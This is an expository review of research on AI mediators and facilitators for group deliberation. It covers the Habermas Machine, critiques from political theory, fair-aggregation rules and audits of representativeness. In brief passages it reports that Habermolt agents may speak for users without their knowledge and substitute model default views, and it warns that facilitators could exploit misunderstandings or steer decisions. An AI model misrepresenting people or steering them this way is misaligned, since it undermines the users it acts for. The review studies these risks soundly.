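The balance might be different for Maya and Tom. Private assistants that read the flatmates' shared conversation would at least see both sides, unlike the chatbots each of them consulted alone. But Tom could not see what Maya's assistant was telling her, and might suspect it was helping her bargain. Members of the hiring groups had little reason to worry about this, because they all received a bonus if the group chose correctly.

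### Finding an answer and settling a dispute

In the hiring task, everyone wanted the same outcome and knew how to judge it. They disagreed only because they had different information, so sharing it could end the disagreement. Flatmates may disagree for the same reason. If Tom hasn't seen the energy bill, a facilitator could help by prompting Maya to mention it. But once they both know all the facts, they may still disagree about what a guest should cost.

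A researcher can't mark their agreement as right or wrong. If they settle on £28, they may have found a fair compromise, or one of them may have given in. A rise in unanimous decisions wouldn't show which had happened. In the hiring task, by contrast, the researchers could check each decision against the ratings. Córdova and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their kind of facilitator helps when there is no correct answer. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports a charity-allocation experiment, where the choice did depend on values. Facilitation did not significantly raise consensus, although participants preferred it.

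The self-reflection trial did involve political values, so its result is more relevant to such disputes. But it measured how people argued, so it provides no evidence that the groups would have made fairer decisions or kept to them.

### Teaching a model to facilitate

The assistants in the gun-control, self-reflection, hiring and city experiments all relied on prompts, and none of the teams trained a model specifically to facilitate. Developers can train a mediator on members' ratings of its statements, but it is harder to judge whether a facilitator's question was useful. The question's effect may appear several messages later, and nobody can replay the same conversation with the facilitator silent.

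In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework*, Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) did train a model for part of the role, which is to look for conflicting beliefs in a conversation and prompt people to re-examine the evidence without giving them the answer. The team used recordings of groups solving a logic puzzle, but members asked probing questions only about three or four times per group. To get enough examples, the researchers had GPT-4o write possible interventions and score them. They then paired higher-scoring interventions with lower-scoring ones, giving 68,618 pairs for the puzzle, and trained their model to prefer the higher-scoring one in each pair. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 pairs from this and a second task. The tests used recorded and simulated conversations, so they do not show how the model would affect a live group.

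*Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes a related training signal, which a model infers from what speakers seem to believe about each other. It also warns that a system could use the same inferences to exploit misunderstandings instead of repairing them. Another possible source of training signal is examples of when a facilitator should speak. In *ProACT*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,244 such examples, including equal numbers where the facilitator should speak and where it should stay silent. They used the examples to test prompted models, with another model as the judge, but a developer could also use similar examples for supervised fine-tuning.

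In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a facilitator learn from real groups without changing the underlying model. They recorded 432 conversations in which groups of three discussed a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity. The facilitator in these conversations followed prompts written by the researchers. A model then read the transcripts, the participants' ratings and the outcomes, and wrote rules for facilitating. Another model, checked against human judgements, compared the interventions produced by each new version of the rules with those produced by the previous version. The final version had 53 rules, many of them about when to stay silent, for example while members are exchanging messages quickly.

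The researchers then tried the rules in 462 new conversations. Participants reported less friction than those in the first set (1.42 against 1.60 on a 5-point scale), and the facilitator used 29% fewer words. Agreement did not improve, with 83.8% of groups agreeing unanimously on a charity compared with 88.2% before, a difference that could be chance. The two sets of conversations took place in separate studies, so the participants may have differed in other ways. Liu and colleagues also point out that their judge assessed each decision separately. It could therefore reward the facilitator for staying silent at every turn without accounting for the effect of a long silence on the group.

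Tasks with right answers offer a clearer signal, because a developer could reward the facilitator whenever a group chose the best candidate. But each reward would require a whole conversation among several people, and the model would learn to help people pool facts. For disputes like Maya and Tom's, a developer could use the measure from the gun-control chats and reward a suggested rewording when its recipient feels better understood. Unlike the usual ratings from a single user, this would let the other party influence the training. It would still reward the feeling of being understood, whether or not the sender had understood anything.

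## The case against optimising for agreement

Even a facilitator rewarded for making people feel understood would learn from a kind of approval. Some political theorists object to using any kind of approval as the target. Most of them write about the Habermas Machine, partly because it is named after Jürgen Habermas, who helped found the theory of deliberative democracy. That theory holds that collective decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have justified them to each other in public argument. These critics doubt that the machine leads people to justify decisions to each other in this way.

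### Agreement without an exchange of reasons

Habermas holds that an agreement gets its authority from the way people reach it. According to the summary of his ethics in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), a rule is valid if everyone affected could agree to it "as participants in rational discourse". They would hear objections, answer them and change their minds only because someone had a better argument.

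In the Habermas Machine, members never answer each other, and the reward model predicts how much they will approve of a draft, whatever their reasons. Suppose Maya and Tom both give six out of seven to "frequent guests should contribute to the bills", Maya because she thinks it is fair and Tom because he is tired of arguing. Their scores are the same even though Tom has not been persuaded.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions "the very nature of the agreement" that a consensus-generating tool produces. Zaghouani reads Volpe as saying that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy, because they cannot contest how the system represents them. Reber, in *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, compares such tools to sophisticated surveys. Sætra, in Communications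 of the ACM, imagines people making policy from isolated pods, each talking only to the machine, and doubts that we should call this deliberation.

A follower of Habermas would not think that having the model argue with each member solves the problem. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper participants in moral argument, because they adapt to what a user writes but do not reflect on their own norms and revise them.

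The critics also dispute the designers' reading of Habermas, that he expected ideal deliberation to end in agreement. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, points out that Habermas described consensus as "unattainable" in a 2022 article. On this reading, people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement, but their discussion has not failed if they still disagree at the end, and whatever they decide remains open to challenge. The designers don't strictly contradict this, because they were describing ideal conditions, but five strangers writing privately for 15 minutes are far from those conditions.

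Tessler and colleagues reply that the statements express "common ground" only in a modest sense, meaning propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Members can still reject a statement, so any authority it has comes from what they do with it afterwards.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, fit machine-written statements into Habermas's own theory, which divides democratic politics into two tracks. In the informal track, people in cafés, unions and campaigns discover problems and form opinions without having to decide anything. In the formal track, parliaments and courts turn public opinion into binding decisions and justify them. A machine-written statement could help people discover problems in the informal track. This answers the objection as long as nobody treats the statement as a decision.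 If the council closed the high street because a model had found wording that residents would approve, the objection would still fully apply.

### Conflicts that a shared text can hide

Agonist theorists such as Chantal Mouffe regard conflict as a permanent part of politics. Palomo Hernández draws on this tradition to argue that no political decision can accommodate every interest, and that a tool built to produce agreement treats disagreement as a failure. Sætra adds that friction is useful because disagreements and emotional reactions show people which values are at stake.

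Closing the high street to traffic might take customers from a shopkeeper and a parking space from a wheelchair user. All the residents could endorse the statement "We want a high street that works for everyone" without settling who bears those losses. The people who lose out might then find it harder to complain, because they had endorsed the statement.

A comparison by Low and colleagues gives some support to the worry about vague wording. Two AI judges rated how specific the consensus statements on their platform were, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The statements that won the vote among users' AI agents averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. When the researchers told Gemini to write something specific, it scored 3.9 and 2.9. Without that instruction or a vote, however, Gemini's statements were just as vague as the winning ones (1.8 and 1.4). Selecting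 for agreement therefore can't be the only cause of the vagueness, and a better prompt removes much of it. Low and colleagues still found that no method was best at both representing users and being specific.

Palomo Hernández also worries about who controls the discussion. In the Habermas Machine experiments, the designers and their model set the questions. One of the designers' examples asked whether to "further increase taxes for corporations", and "further" may suggest that those taxes have already gone up a lot. Participants could not change the question or the procedure, whereas Habermas requires both to be open to challenge. This is a weaker objection to the machine itself, as Palomo Hernández partly concedes, because a town could let its residents choose the questions.

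The objection about organisations is harder to answer. Parties, unions and campaign groups have no role in the process, because each participant writes alone. Four wheelchair users who write separately contribute four opinions out of 100, but a disability organisation could publicise their case and bargain with the council. Zaghouani reports that Oleart and Palomo Hernández argue more generally that treating democracy's troubles as technical problems takes the politics out of them and sidelines the organisations that link citizens to the state. Palomo Hernández also suspects that Google benefits from the research, since a helpful use of AI may weaken demands for regulation. That may be true, but it is a conjecture about motives and doesn't affect whether the machine hides conflicts.

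The usual reply is that a group statement can record a disagreement. Tessler and colleagues suggest the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which could set the agenda for a later vote or negotiation. The residents might agree to keep the disabled parking and say that they are divided about weekday closures.

Zaghouani proposes a system that would require this. Every draft must include at least one minority criticism and a line that names any unresolved conflict of values. The system then scores the drafts on more than approval:

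score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how closely the draft matches each body of opinion, and diversity does the same for minority views. Erasure measures how far the draft omits important criticisms, so it is subtracted from the total. The weights on the four measures add up to 1. Suppose a platitude scores 0.9 for endorsement, 0.3 for coverage, 0.2 for diversity and 0.8 for erasure, while a franker draft scores 0.6, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2. If only endorsement counts, the platitude scores higher. If each measure has a weight of 0.25, the franker draft scores 0.475 and the platitude 0.15.

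Members could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them, and nothing would pass until people ratified it. To trace a clause to its sources, the system would regenerate it with individual contributions removed and compare the results. Nobody has tested this design with a group. The system would also measure coverage by similarity of meaning, so a clause such as "some residents are worried about parking" might score well without making any concession. Choosing the weights is a political decision, and Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree on limits for them beforehand.

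A Habermas Machine session can end without agreement, so Palomo Hernández goes too far in claiming that the design rules this out. Members could dissent to the end, as one did in the session on compulsory voting, and a draft could describe a disagreement. But such a draft wins only if the reward model predicts that members will prefer it. Members also have limited power to reject statements, because their final choice in a standard session is between two that the machine wrote.

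### Predicting approval and forming a common will

Revel and Pénigaud argue that even a model that predicted everyone's preferences perfectly would not discover what the group wants, because there is no single collective will to find. They illustrate this with seven voters and three candidates. The table applies their example to the high street.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
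|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Close it all week | Close it at weekends | Leave it open |
| 2 | Close it at weekends | Leave it open | Close it all week |
| 1 | Leave it open | Close it at weekends | Close it all week |

If the option with the most first choices wins, the street closes all week. Another common rule gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. Weekend closure then wins with nine points, against eight for full closure and four for leaving the street open. Full closure would also win under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, because four of the seven residents prefer it to each alternative. Both results are defensible, so whoever picks the rule helps to decide what counts as the residents' will. Preferences also depend on how the organisers ask for them. People may vote differently in secret than in public, and it isn't obvious which vote reflects what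 they really want.

Deliberation is also supposed to change what people want. Residents who hear about the disabled parking may come to care about it, or think of an option that nobody had at the start. Revel and Pénigaud object that most AI tools of this kind infer preferences and are not meant to change them. They see the Habermas Machine as a first step beyond this, since participants reconsider their views when they criticise the draft.

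The same authors see a further difference between a model's output and the work of a citizens' assembly. Members of an assembly may meet over many months. They form bonds, come to think of themselves as a group and take joint responsibility for their proposals. People who write separately to a model do not become a group in this sense. If the council ignored their statement, there might be nobody to defend it.

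Revel and Pénigaud conclude that people should use these statements to explore what they might want, never as binding decisions. Anyone can understand how votes are counted in an election, but people cannot inspect how a language model weighs their words, and the model cannot be held responsible for the result as an elected official can. This argument about accountability seems stronger than the one about group bonds, because most voters in a national election never meet each other either, and few people think this makes the result illegitimate.

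Their own proposal, AI Reflectors, does not remove the difficulty. A model would question each person about their views and summarise where people agree and where their differences are irreconcilable, possibly without predicting any ratings. The proposers judge that its output would be harder to interpret than the Habermas Machine's, which makes it even more important to keep that output advisory.

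Defenders of AI mediation can also point out that the alternatives have flaws. Revel and Pénigaud note that typically only 8–13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept, and few are ever invited. Organisers usually frame the assembly's question, and members may agree out of conformity. For a city of a million people, the realistic alternative to AI mediation may be an opinion poll or no consultation at all.

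That defence is weaker for Maya and Tom, who can talk in their kitchen, because a mediator could replace a real conversation between them. Palomo Hernández would also deny that adding participants is enough, because deliberation influences the wider public through parties, unions and other organisations, and the machine includes none of them.

### Habermolt and the loss of practice

Members of a Habermas Machine group only write to the machine and judge its statements. Palomo Hernández argues that this makes the skills of giving reasons and answering objections unnecessary, and that delegating such tasks to AI may weaken those skills. For example, if flatmates always asked a mediator to propose terms, they might get worse at settling quarrels themselves.

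Habermolt, Low and colleagues' platform, takes delegation much further. Each user's AI agent interviews them and keeps notes. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those it judges its notes sufficient for. It writes an opinion on the user's behalf, ranks the statements other agents have proposed, and may add one of its own. The platform picks the current winner from these rankings using the Schulze method. When an agent adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next review it. All of this may happen without the user's knowledge.

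Users can correct anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows them the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. By May 2026 the platform had 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. Yet only eight of the 91 people whose opinions came from platform-hosted agents had ever revised one.

This could mean that most users were satisfied, but the agents may have been filling gaps in their notes with the models' own default views. Low and colleagues scored how similar in meaning the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview with the user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions, and opinions from agents hosted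 elsewhere, which presumably used a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747). The evidence is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions followed a topic interview and the researchers did not check directly whether the opinions matched users' views.

Corrections also have limited effect. A change to the agent's notes affects its future contributions, but the user has to find and fix past ones individually, so the work grows as the agent contributes more. The platform also cannot distinguish a user correcting an agent's mistake from a user who has changed their mind. Low and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation is meant to transform people's views, and that in Habermolt the agents do most of the deliberating. A user might still change their mind after reading the winning statement, but the platform cannot yet show whether this happens.

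Habermolt shows that people can be absent from a deliberation held on their behalf, but nobody measured whether they lose any skill as a result. Many of its users would probably never have discussed these topics with strangers, so they had little practice to lose. AI can also give people practice, as the chatbot did before the discussions in the self-reflection trial by Li, Qian and colleagues. The risk of losing skill is greatest where a model takes over disputes that people would otherwise settle themselves.

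### What evidence could answer

The worry about skill is a prediction, so researchers could test it. They could recruit groups of people who share homes or run clubs together and follow them through several months of ordinary disputes. One set of groups would use an AI mediator, a second would get no help, and a third would be coached by a model but reach their own conclusions. Then every group would settle a new dispute without help. If the groups used to a mediator gave fewer reasons than the unaided groups, or failed more often to reach workable terms, that would support the critics. The coached groups' results would show whether the harm came from using AI in general or from letting it reach the conclusion for them.

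Researchers could also test whether agreement hides conflict by asking each member who endorses a statement to write down privately what it commits them to and who will bear the burden. Contradictory answers would suggest that the wording had concealed the dispute. So would the same dispute returning a few months later, especially if most of the complaints came from those with less power. If members understood the terms alike and those with less power still supported them, the objection would be much weaker in such cases. An agonist could still hold that open opposition is valuable in itself.

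Evidence matters less to the objections about legitimacy and the common will. An experiment could compare a mediated group with one that talked face to face for the same length of time, by asking members to explain their own reasons and their opponents'. If the mediated group did just as well, the machine would have given that group some of the understanding that Habermas expected from argument. But someone who thinks citizens owe each other reasons directly would still find the procedure inadequate. An experiment also cannot determine which voting rule expresses the true will of the seven residents. A survey might find that most people would accept binding decisions from a mediator, but Revel and Pénigaud would answer that people cannot give informed consent to a process they cannot inspect.

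## Measuring whether a group statement is fair to every member

A mediator that writes many drafts needs a rule for choosing one, and the rule can decide whether an outvoted member gets a statement they can accept. The 2022 system averaged members' predicted scores, and the Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method. Both can favour a majority and leave one member worse off. Researchers have proposed several alternatives but have tested most of them on simulated preferences rather than on people.

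### From the average to the worst-off member

Suppose five people rate two statements on the 7-point scale. Four give statement A a 7 and the fifth gives it a 1. All five give statement B a 5.

Bakker and colleagues took their formula from a family of social welfare functions in which a single number, α, sets how heavily inequality counts against a statement:

W = ((u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

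Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) is used there instead. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score. Economists call this last case Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging a society by how its worst-off members fare.

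| Rule | Statement A | Statement B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 5.8 | 5.0 | A |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.7 | 5.0 | B |
| Minimum (α → ∞) | 1.0 | 5.0 | B |
| Majority vote | 4 votes | 1 vote | A |

The choice switches from A to B when α reaches about 0.8. The mathematics can't settle which value of α is right. Choosing B lowers four people's scores by two points each and raises the fifth person's by four, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a good exchange. Ranking drafts by their minimum score is an extreme choice because it ignores everyone except the lowest scorer. It would place B above even a draft that scored 7 with four members and 4.9 with the fifth. It also rewards exaggeration, since any member could block a draft by convincing the system that they hate it.

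### Why changing the formula made no difference in 2022

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of formula mattered in practice. Their system picked drafts for real groups by the average, by the geometric mean and by the minimum. Participants rated the chosen drafts, and the team scored each one under all three formulas. If the formulas worked as intended, the drafts picked by each formula should have scored highest under that formula.

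None of them did. In the only comparison with a result that chance could not easily explain, drafts picked by the average did better for the least satisfied member than drafts picked by the minimum, which was the opposite of the intended effect.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that using the average already helped dissenters. In their main evaluation, the version that used the average raised both the group's mean rating and its lowest rating, compared with the simpler versions. If the draft with the highest average rating usually also has the highest minimum rating, all three formulas will tend to pick similar drafts.

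A lack of real alternatives may also have contributed. All 16 drafts came from one model trained on one style of statement, so many rounds may not have offered a choice as stark as the one between A and B. The team also suspects that the participants were fairly alike to begin with.

Another explanation is that the reward model's scores are not reliably comparable between people. If the model scored every draft three points too low for Maya, the average would still pick the same draft, because every draft's total would fall equally. But the error could make Maya the lowest scorer on every draft, and the minimum would then pick her favourite, however unhappy the others were. The geometric mean has a milder form of the same weakness. The minimum may therefore have failed in 2022 because it favoured someone who was not actually the least satisfied. The experiment cannot distinguish between these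 explanations, so its result does not show that the formulas are interchangeable.

### Rankings and near-copies

The Habermas Machine selects a statement using members' rankings instead of scores, and it uses the Schulze method to stop near-copies from splitting the vote. Suppose three of five members hold one view and two hold another, and the model writes three nearly identical statements of the majority view and one of the minority view. If each majority member ranks a different copy first, counting only first choices gives each copy one vote and the minority statement two, so the minority statement wins.

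The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. Each copy beats the minority statement by three to two, so one of the copies wins. Pairwise comparisons can also go round in a circle, and the rule needs a way to break it. Suppose that seven people compare statements X, Y and Z:

- X beats Y by five to two, a margin of 3.
- Y beats Z by five to two, a margin of 3.
- Z beats X by four to three, a margin of 1.

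The Schulze method compares chains of victories, giving each chain the strength of its narrowest win. The chain from X through Y to Z has a strength of 3, while the chain from Z to X has a strength of only 1, so X ranks above Z despite losing to it directly. The only chain from Y back to X includes Z's narrow win over X, so X also ranks above Y and is the winner.

Voting theorists call two options clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that the Schulze method is independent of clones, meaning that removing one clone cannot move the win from the pair to a rival, or from a rival to the pair. Drafts from a language model are rarely perfect clones, because some voter will usually rank a third statement between two similar ones. In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) proves that with four or more options the guarantee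 can fail however few voters do this. In one constructed election, one of two near-copies wins when both stand, but an option outside the pair wins if either is withdrawn.

This is less worrying for the vote that Habermas Machine participants cast themselves, which has five voters and four statements. Another of Delemazure's theorems implies that one of two near-copies can always be removed from such a vote harmlessly, unless the four statements form a circle in which each beats the next. Delemazure also examined 2,581 of these votes, along with Scottish local elections and figure skating results. In general, the closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner. The theorem is less reassuring for the simulated election among 16 drafts, where circles can form in more ways.

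### A veto in proportion to numbers

Protection against copies does not help the person who gave statement A a 1. Four of the five prefer A, so A wins under the Schulze method, and it would still win if only three did. Chooi and colleagues argue that such a rule is unsuitable for finding common ground. They imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method elects it, and the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one would because the method protects against copies.

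One proposed test is the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A statement passes if no subgroup can block it. A subgroup can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of alternatives to it, and that set makes up a larger share of the alternatives than 100% minus the subgroup's share of the members. A fifth of the members would therefore have to agree on more than 80% of the alternatives, while four-fifths would have to agree on more than 20%. In the example of the insult, any subgroup with more than 1% of the members could block it by preferring the 99 neutral statements.

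Moulin also described a procedure that always finds a statement that passes. Members take turns striking out the remaining draft they like least until one is left. Suppose the mediator has written 16 drafts, 13 similar to B and three similar to A, and each of the five members takes three turns. The dissenter strikes out all three A drafts and the other four members strike out 12 B drafts, which leaves one B draft. If the mediator had written 12 B drafts and four A drafts, an A draft would be left.

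The outcome therefore depends on what the model tends to write. Chooi and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives fringe statements little weight, but they acknowledge that the mix of drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. If the model rarely writes statements that a minority would like, that minority has few alternatives to fall back on, so any bias in the drafts also biases the veto.

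The guarantee is also hard to extend beyond the drafts being considered. Chooi and colleagues give a formula for how many drafts would make the result hold, with high probability, against everything the model might write. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 10,800 drafts, regardless of population size. They prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

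The experiments tested several rules on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people. The Schulze method and simple first-choice voting sometimes picked statements that failed the fairness test by a wide margin. Asking a language model directly for a common-ground statement worked well, unless the model was poorly matched to the population. No people rated the statements, so the results show how often each rule meets this definition of fairness, not whether minorities would be happier with the outcome.

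A small minority's veto can also seem excessive when nearly everyone else approves of a proposal. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in studying which options should count as having society's consent. In its version of the veto core, a minority's power to block an option depends on how much approval that option has. The rule falls between protecting minorities in proportion to their size and following the majority.

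### Building fairness into each word

All of these rules choose from finished drafts, so they cannot help a member whose views are missing from every draft. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the Habermas Machine has no special mechanism to make its drafts represent the whole group. It only avoids producing exact duplicates.

Blair and Larson apply fairness earlier, while the model is writing the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible texts form a branching tree. Blair and Larson represent each member with a copy of the model prompted with that member's opinion. They assume that the higher the probability this copy assigns to the next token, the better the token suits the member.

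Their strongest guarantee applies to a lottery over complete statements, and it uses an idea from game theory called the core. Suppose a lottery p gives member i an expected benefit Uᵢ(p). A subgroup S of the n members may take its proportional share of the probability, |S|/n, and spend it on a lottery p′ of its own. The subgroup blocks p if, for every member i in S,

(|S| / n) × Uᵢ(p′) ≥ Uᵢ(p)

and at least one member does strictly better. The core consists of the lotteries that no subgroup can block.

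Suppose three people want only statement X and two want only statement Y, and each gets a benefit of 1 from their preferred statement and 0 from the other. If the group always publishes X, the two can block this, because putting their 40% share of the probability on Y would give each of them an expected benefit of 0.4 instead of 0. The group could instead use the lottery that maximises the product of all five expected benefits. If X has probability x, the product is x³(1−x)², which is highest at x = 0.6. The two then get an expected benefit of 0.4 each, the same as they could get alone, so they have no reason to block the lottery.

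A lottery p that maximises the product of the members' utilities is always in the core, by a known result that Blair and Larson build on. Moving a little probability from p to any other lottery p′ cannot raise the product. By calculus, this means that the ratios Uᵢ(p′)/Uᵢ(p) sum to at most n over all n members. If a subgroup S could block p with some p′, each member of S would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and at least one would have more. Their ratios alone would then sum to more than n, which is a contradiction.

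Given the ratings of A and B, this method would choose between them by coin toss. The four would expect a 6 on average and the fifth person a 3. That is fair before the toss, but half the time the fifth person would still end up with a statement they rate at 1. Fair odds may not satisfy a group that wants to sign one text.

The method also has to list every possible statement, which is infeasible for texts of normal length. Blair and Larson demonstrated it on artificial trees with 81 possible texts. For longer texts, they propose choosing blocks of several tokens at a time. The guarantee then covers only the texts that remain possible, and they prove that the excluded texts could be better by any amount.

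### One statement, written for the least satisfied member

For a single statement, Blair and Larson try to maximise the benefit to the worst-off member instead of using the core. One of their methods, beam search, keeps four partial statements at a time. It extends each by one token, scores every continuation by how well it suits the member least satisfied with it, and keeps the best four.

In the perplexity test described earlier, beam search scored 2.87, much better than either version of the Habermas Machine (lower is better). But beam search had an advantage because it built its statements to score well on the same measure the test used, computed with the same Llama model.

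A second test, on five questions, was more demanding. Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements, and Gemma, Llama and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each assessed them. GPT-4.1 ranked six statements on behalf of each member, and the table shows the worst rank across members, averaged over the runs. Lower is better in every column. "Best of 50" means writing 50 complete drafts and keeping the one that best suits its least satisfied member.

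| Method | Perplexity, Gemma | Perplexity, Llama | Worst rank, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine, five drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Beam search's lead over the Habermas Machine shrinks from about nine points to about two when a different model scores the statements, and GPT-4.1 rated the two methods similarly. The simplest method did best throughout. It resembles the minimum rule that made no difference in 2022, but it chose from about three times as many drafts. Such a rule may need more drafts to make a difference, but these figures are weak evidence for that because no people rated the statements.

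Blair and Larson prove nothing about the fairness of the single statements. Choosing tokens to suit the least satisfied member could even encourage the vagueness that critics of consensus fear, because a noncommittal phrase rarely offends anyone. They noticed this risk in methods that look only one token ahead, so they designed another that looks several tokens ahead, so that a statement could include a contentious point and then qualify it.

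### Auditing summaries of many opinions

An audit checks finished texts against the opinions they are supposed to represent. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) presents DeliberationBank, a dataset built for this purpose. The researchers asked 3,000 Americans for written opinions on ten questions, 300 people per question, covering topics such as tipping, tariffs and compulsory vaccination. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then judged one summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

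The researchers then had language models make the same judgements from the same written opinions. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with people's ratings. The correlation did not exceed 0.4 on any aspect of quality, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the best model averaged only about 0.20. This matters beyond DeliberationBank because many of the comparisons between mediators rely on model judges. DeliberationJudge, a small model that the team trained on the human judgements, did better, with a correlation of about 0.48.

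The team used DeliberationJudge to score summaries by 18 models. The overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from most Americans'. The summaries got lower scores for how well they represented those who said yes. On the rescaled ratings, the gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs (roughly two-thirds of a point on the original 5-point scale) and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives (less than a fifth of a point).

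The researchers also used software to pick out opinions whose meaning was unusual. Across all ten questions, these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, and the gap appeared for every model. When the team picked the same number of opinions at random, the gap was about 0.001, so group size cannot explain the difference.

The two methods found almost entirely different people, with an overlap of under 10% on both questions. One person who felt unusual said they were unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, but many others had said the same. The software picked out someone who valued tariffs for restarting conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. It would hardly be unfair to the second person to leave kombucha out of a summary of 1,000 opinions. Neither method looks for people with more at stake, such as the wheelchair users who would lose their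 parking on the high street.

A bigger weakness is that the minority scores come from DeliberationJudge rather than from the people concerned. A judge trained mostly on common opinions may be least reliable on rare ones, and could give them low scores for that reason alone. The random comparison does not rule this out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* therefore gives good reason to suspect that summaries underrepresent unusual views, but the size of the gap is uncertain. It also tested summaries, which are meant to describe opinion, rather than group statements written for members to endorse.

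### When the system misjudges an unusual member

The same weakness affects any rule that a mediator applies to predicted preferences. Suppose the reward model predicts that the fifth person will give statement A a 6, when they would actually give it a 1. A's predicted average and geometric mean are then both about 6.8, and its minimum is 6. All three formulas choose A over B, including the one meant to protect the worst-off, and the choice looks fair to everyone except the fifth person. Under the veto procedure, the system would cast the fifth person's vetoes against the wrong drafts.

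Errors of this kind are most likely for people whose views do not fit the usual pattern. A wheelchair user might write that closing the high street would make it impossible to reach the chemist. A reward model could reasonably predict that they would oppose any closure, although they would happily accept a plan that kept the disabled parking. Overall accuracy can hide the problem, because a model that always predicts four members correctly and gets the fifth wrong is still right 80% of the time. Measuring how much minority opinions influence the Habermas Machine's wording doesn't reveal such errors either, since the measure is based on how similar texts are, not on whether anyone is satisfied.

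Besides letting members correct the predictions, Tessler and colleagues suggest that the system could consider a range of possible preferences for each member instead of a single best guess, or ask a member a follow-up question when it is unsure. They also mention methods of combining rankings that are less sensitive to outliers. Those methods could reduce the influence of the one person who disagrees, because an outlying prediction may be correct rather than a mistake.

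Researchers can settle whether a mediator serves minority members only by using those members' own ratings. An experiment could identify them before the discussion in three ways: by their position on the question, by whether they see themselves as a minority, and by how much the decision would affect them. Everyone would rate and rank the same drafts. The researchers would use only rounds in which different rules for choosing a winner lead to different drafts, since otherwise they would probably repeat the null finding of 2022. For each rule, they would determine one winner from members' real preferences and another from the system's predictions, then compare minority members' ratings of the two.

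If minority members are content with the winners based on real preferences but not with those based on predictions, the problem is the reward model. If they are dissatisfied even when the minimum and the veto are applied to real preferences, the drafts contained nothing acceptable to them, and the drafting model needs improvement. The researchers could also repeat the left-out-opinion test for minority members alone, to see whether what they write affects the text. They should report how many minority members at least somewhat agree with each winner, because an average could hide a few people who are dissatisfied with every statement. The majority's ratings of the same winners would show how much the extra protection reduces everyone else's satisfaction.

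## Whether the model changes what a group decides

A mediator could change what a group decides even if it predicts every member's preferences correctly. Steering is a change in the decision that comes from the mediator or facilitator rather than the members. If a council consults residents through a model and they choose to close the high street, the council needs to know whether they would have chosen that without the model.

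### How to detect steering

The most direct test is to randomly assign some groups to decide with the model and others to decide without it. If 75% of the assisted groups decide to close a street and only 60% of the others do, the model probably made the difference. Giving similar groups different models shows whether the choice of model matters, but it misses any bias the models share. Recording members' views beforehand shows how far each group moved, but people also change their minds in ordinary discussions, so this method also needs comparison groups without a model.

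A model that changes a group's decision may improve it. In the hiring experiment by Córdova and colleagues, facilitated groups chose the best candidate far more often and sent about 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. The influence of facilitation was mostly helpful there, but a dispute about a high street has no right answer, so the influence can't be checked in the same way.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a model's influence on political questions with that of a deliberative poll. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and answers the survey again. The study surveyed 4,088 Americans on 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Most then discussed the proposals one-to-one with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel.

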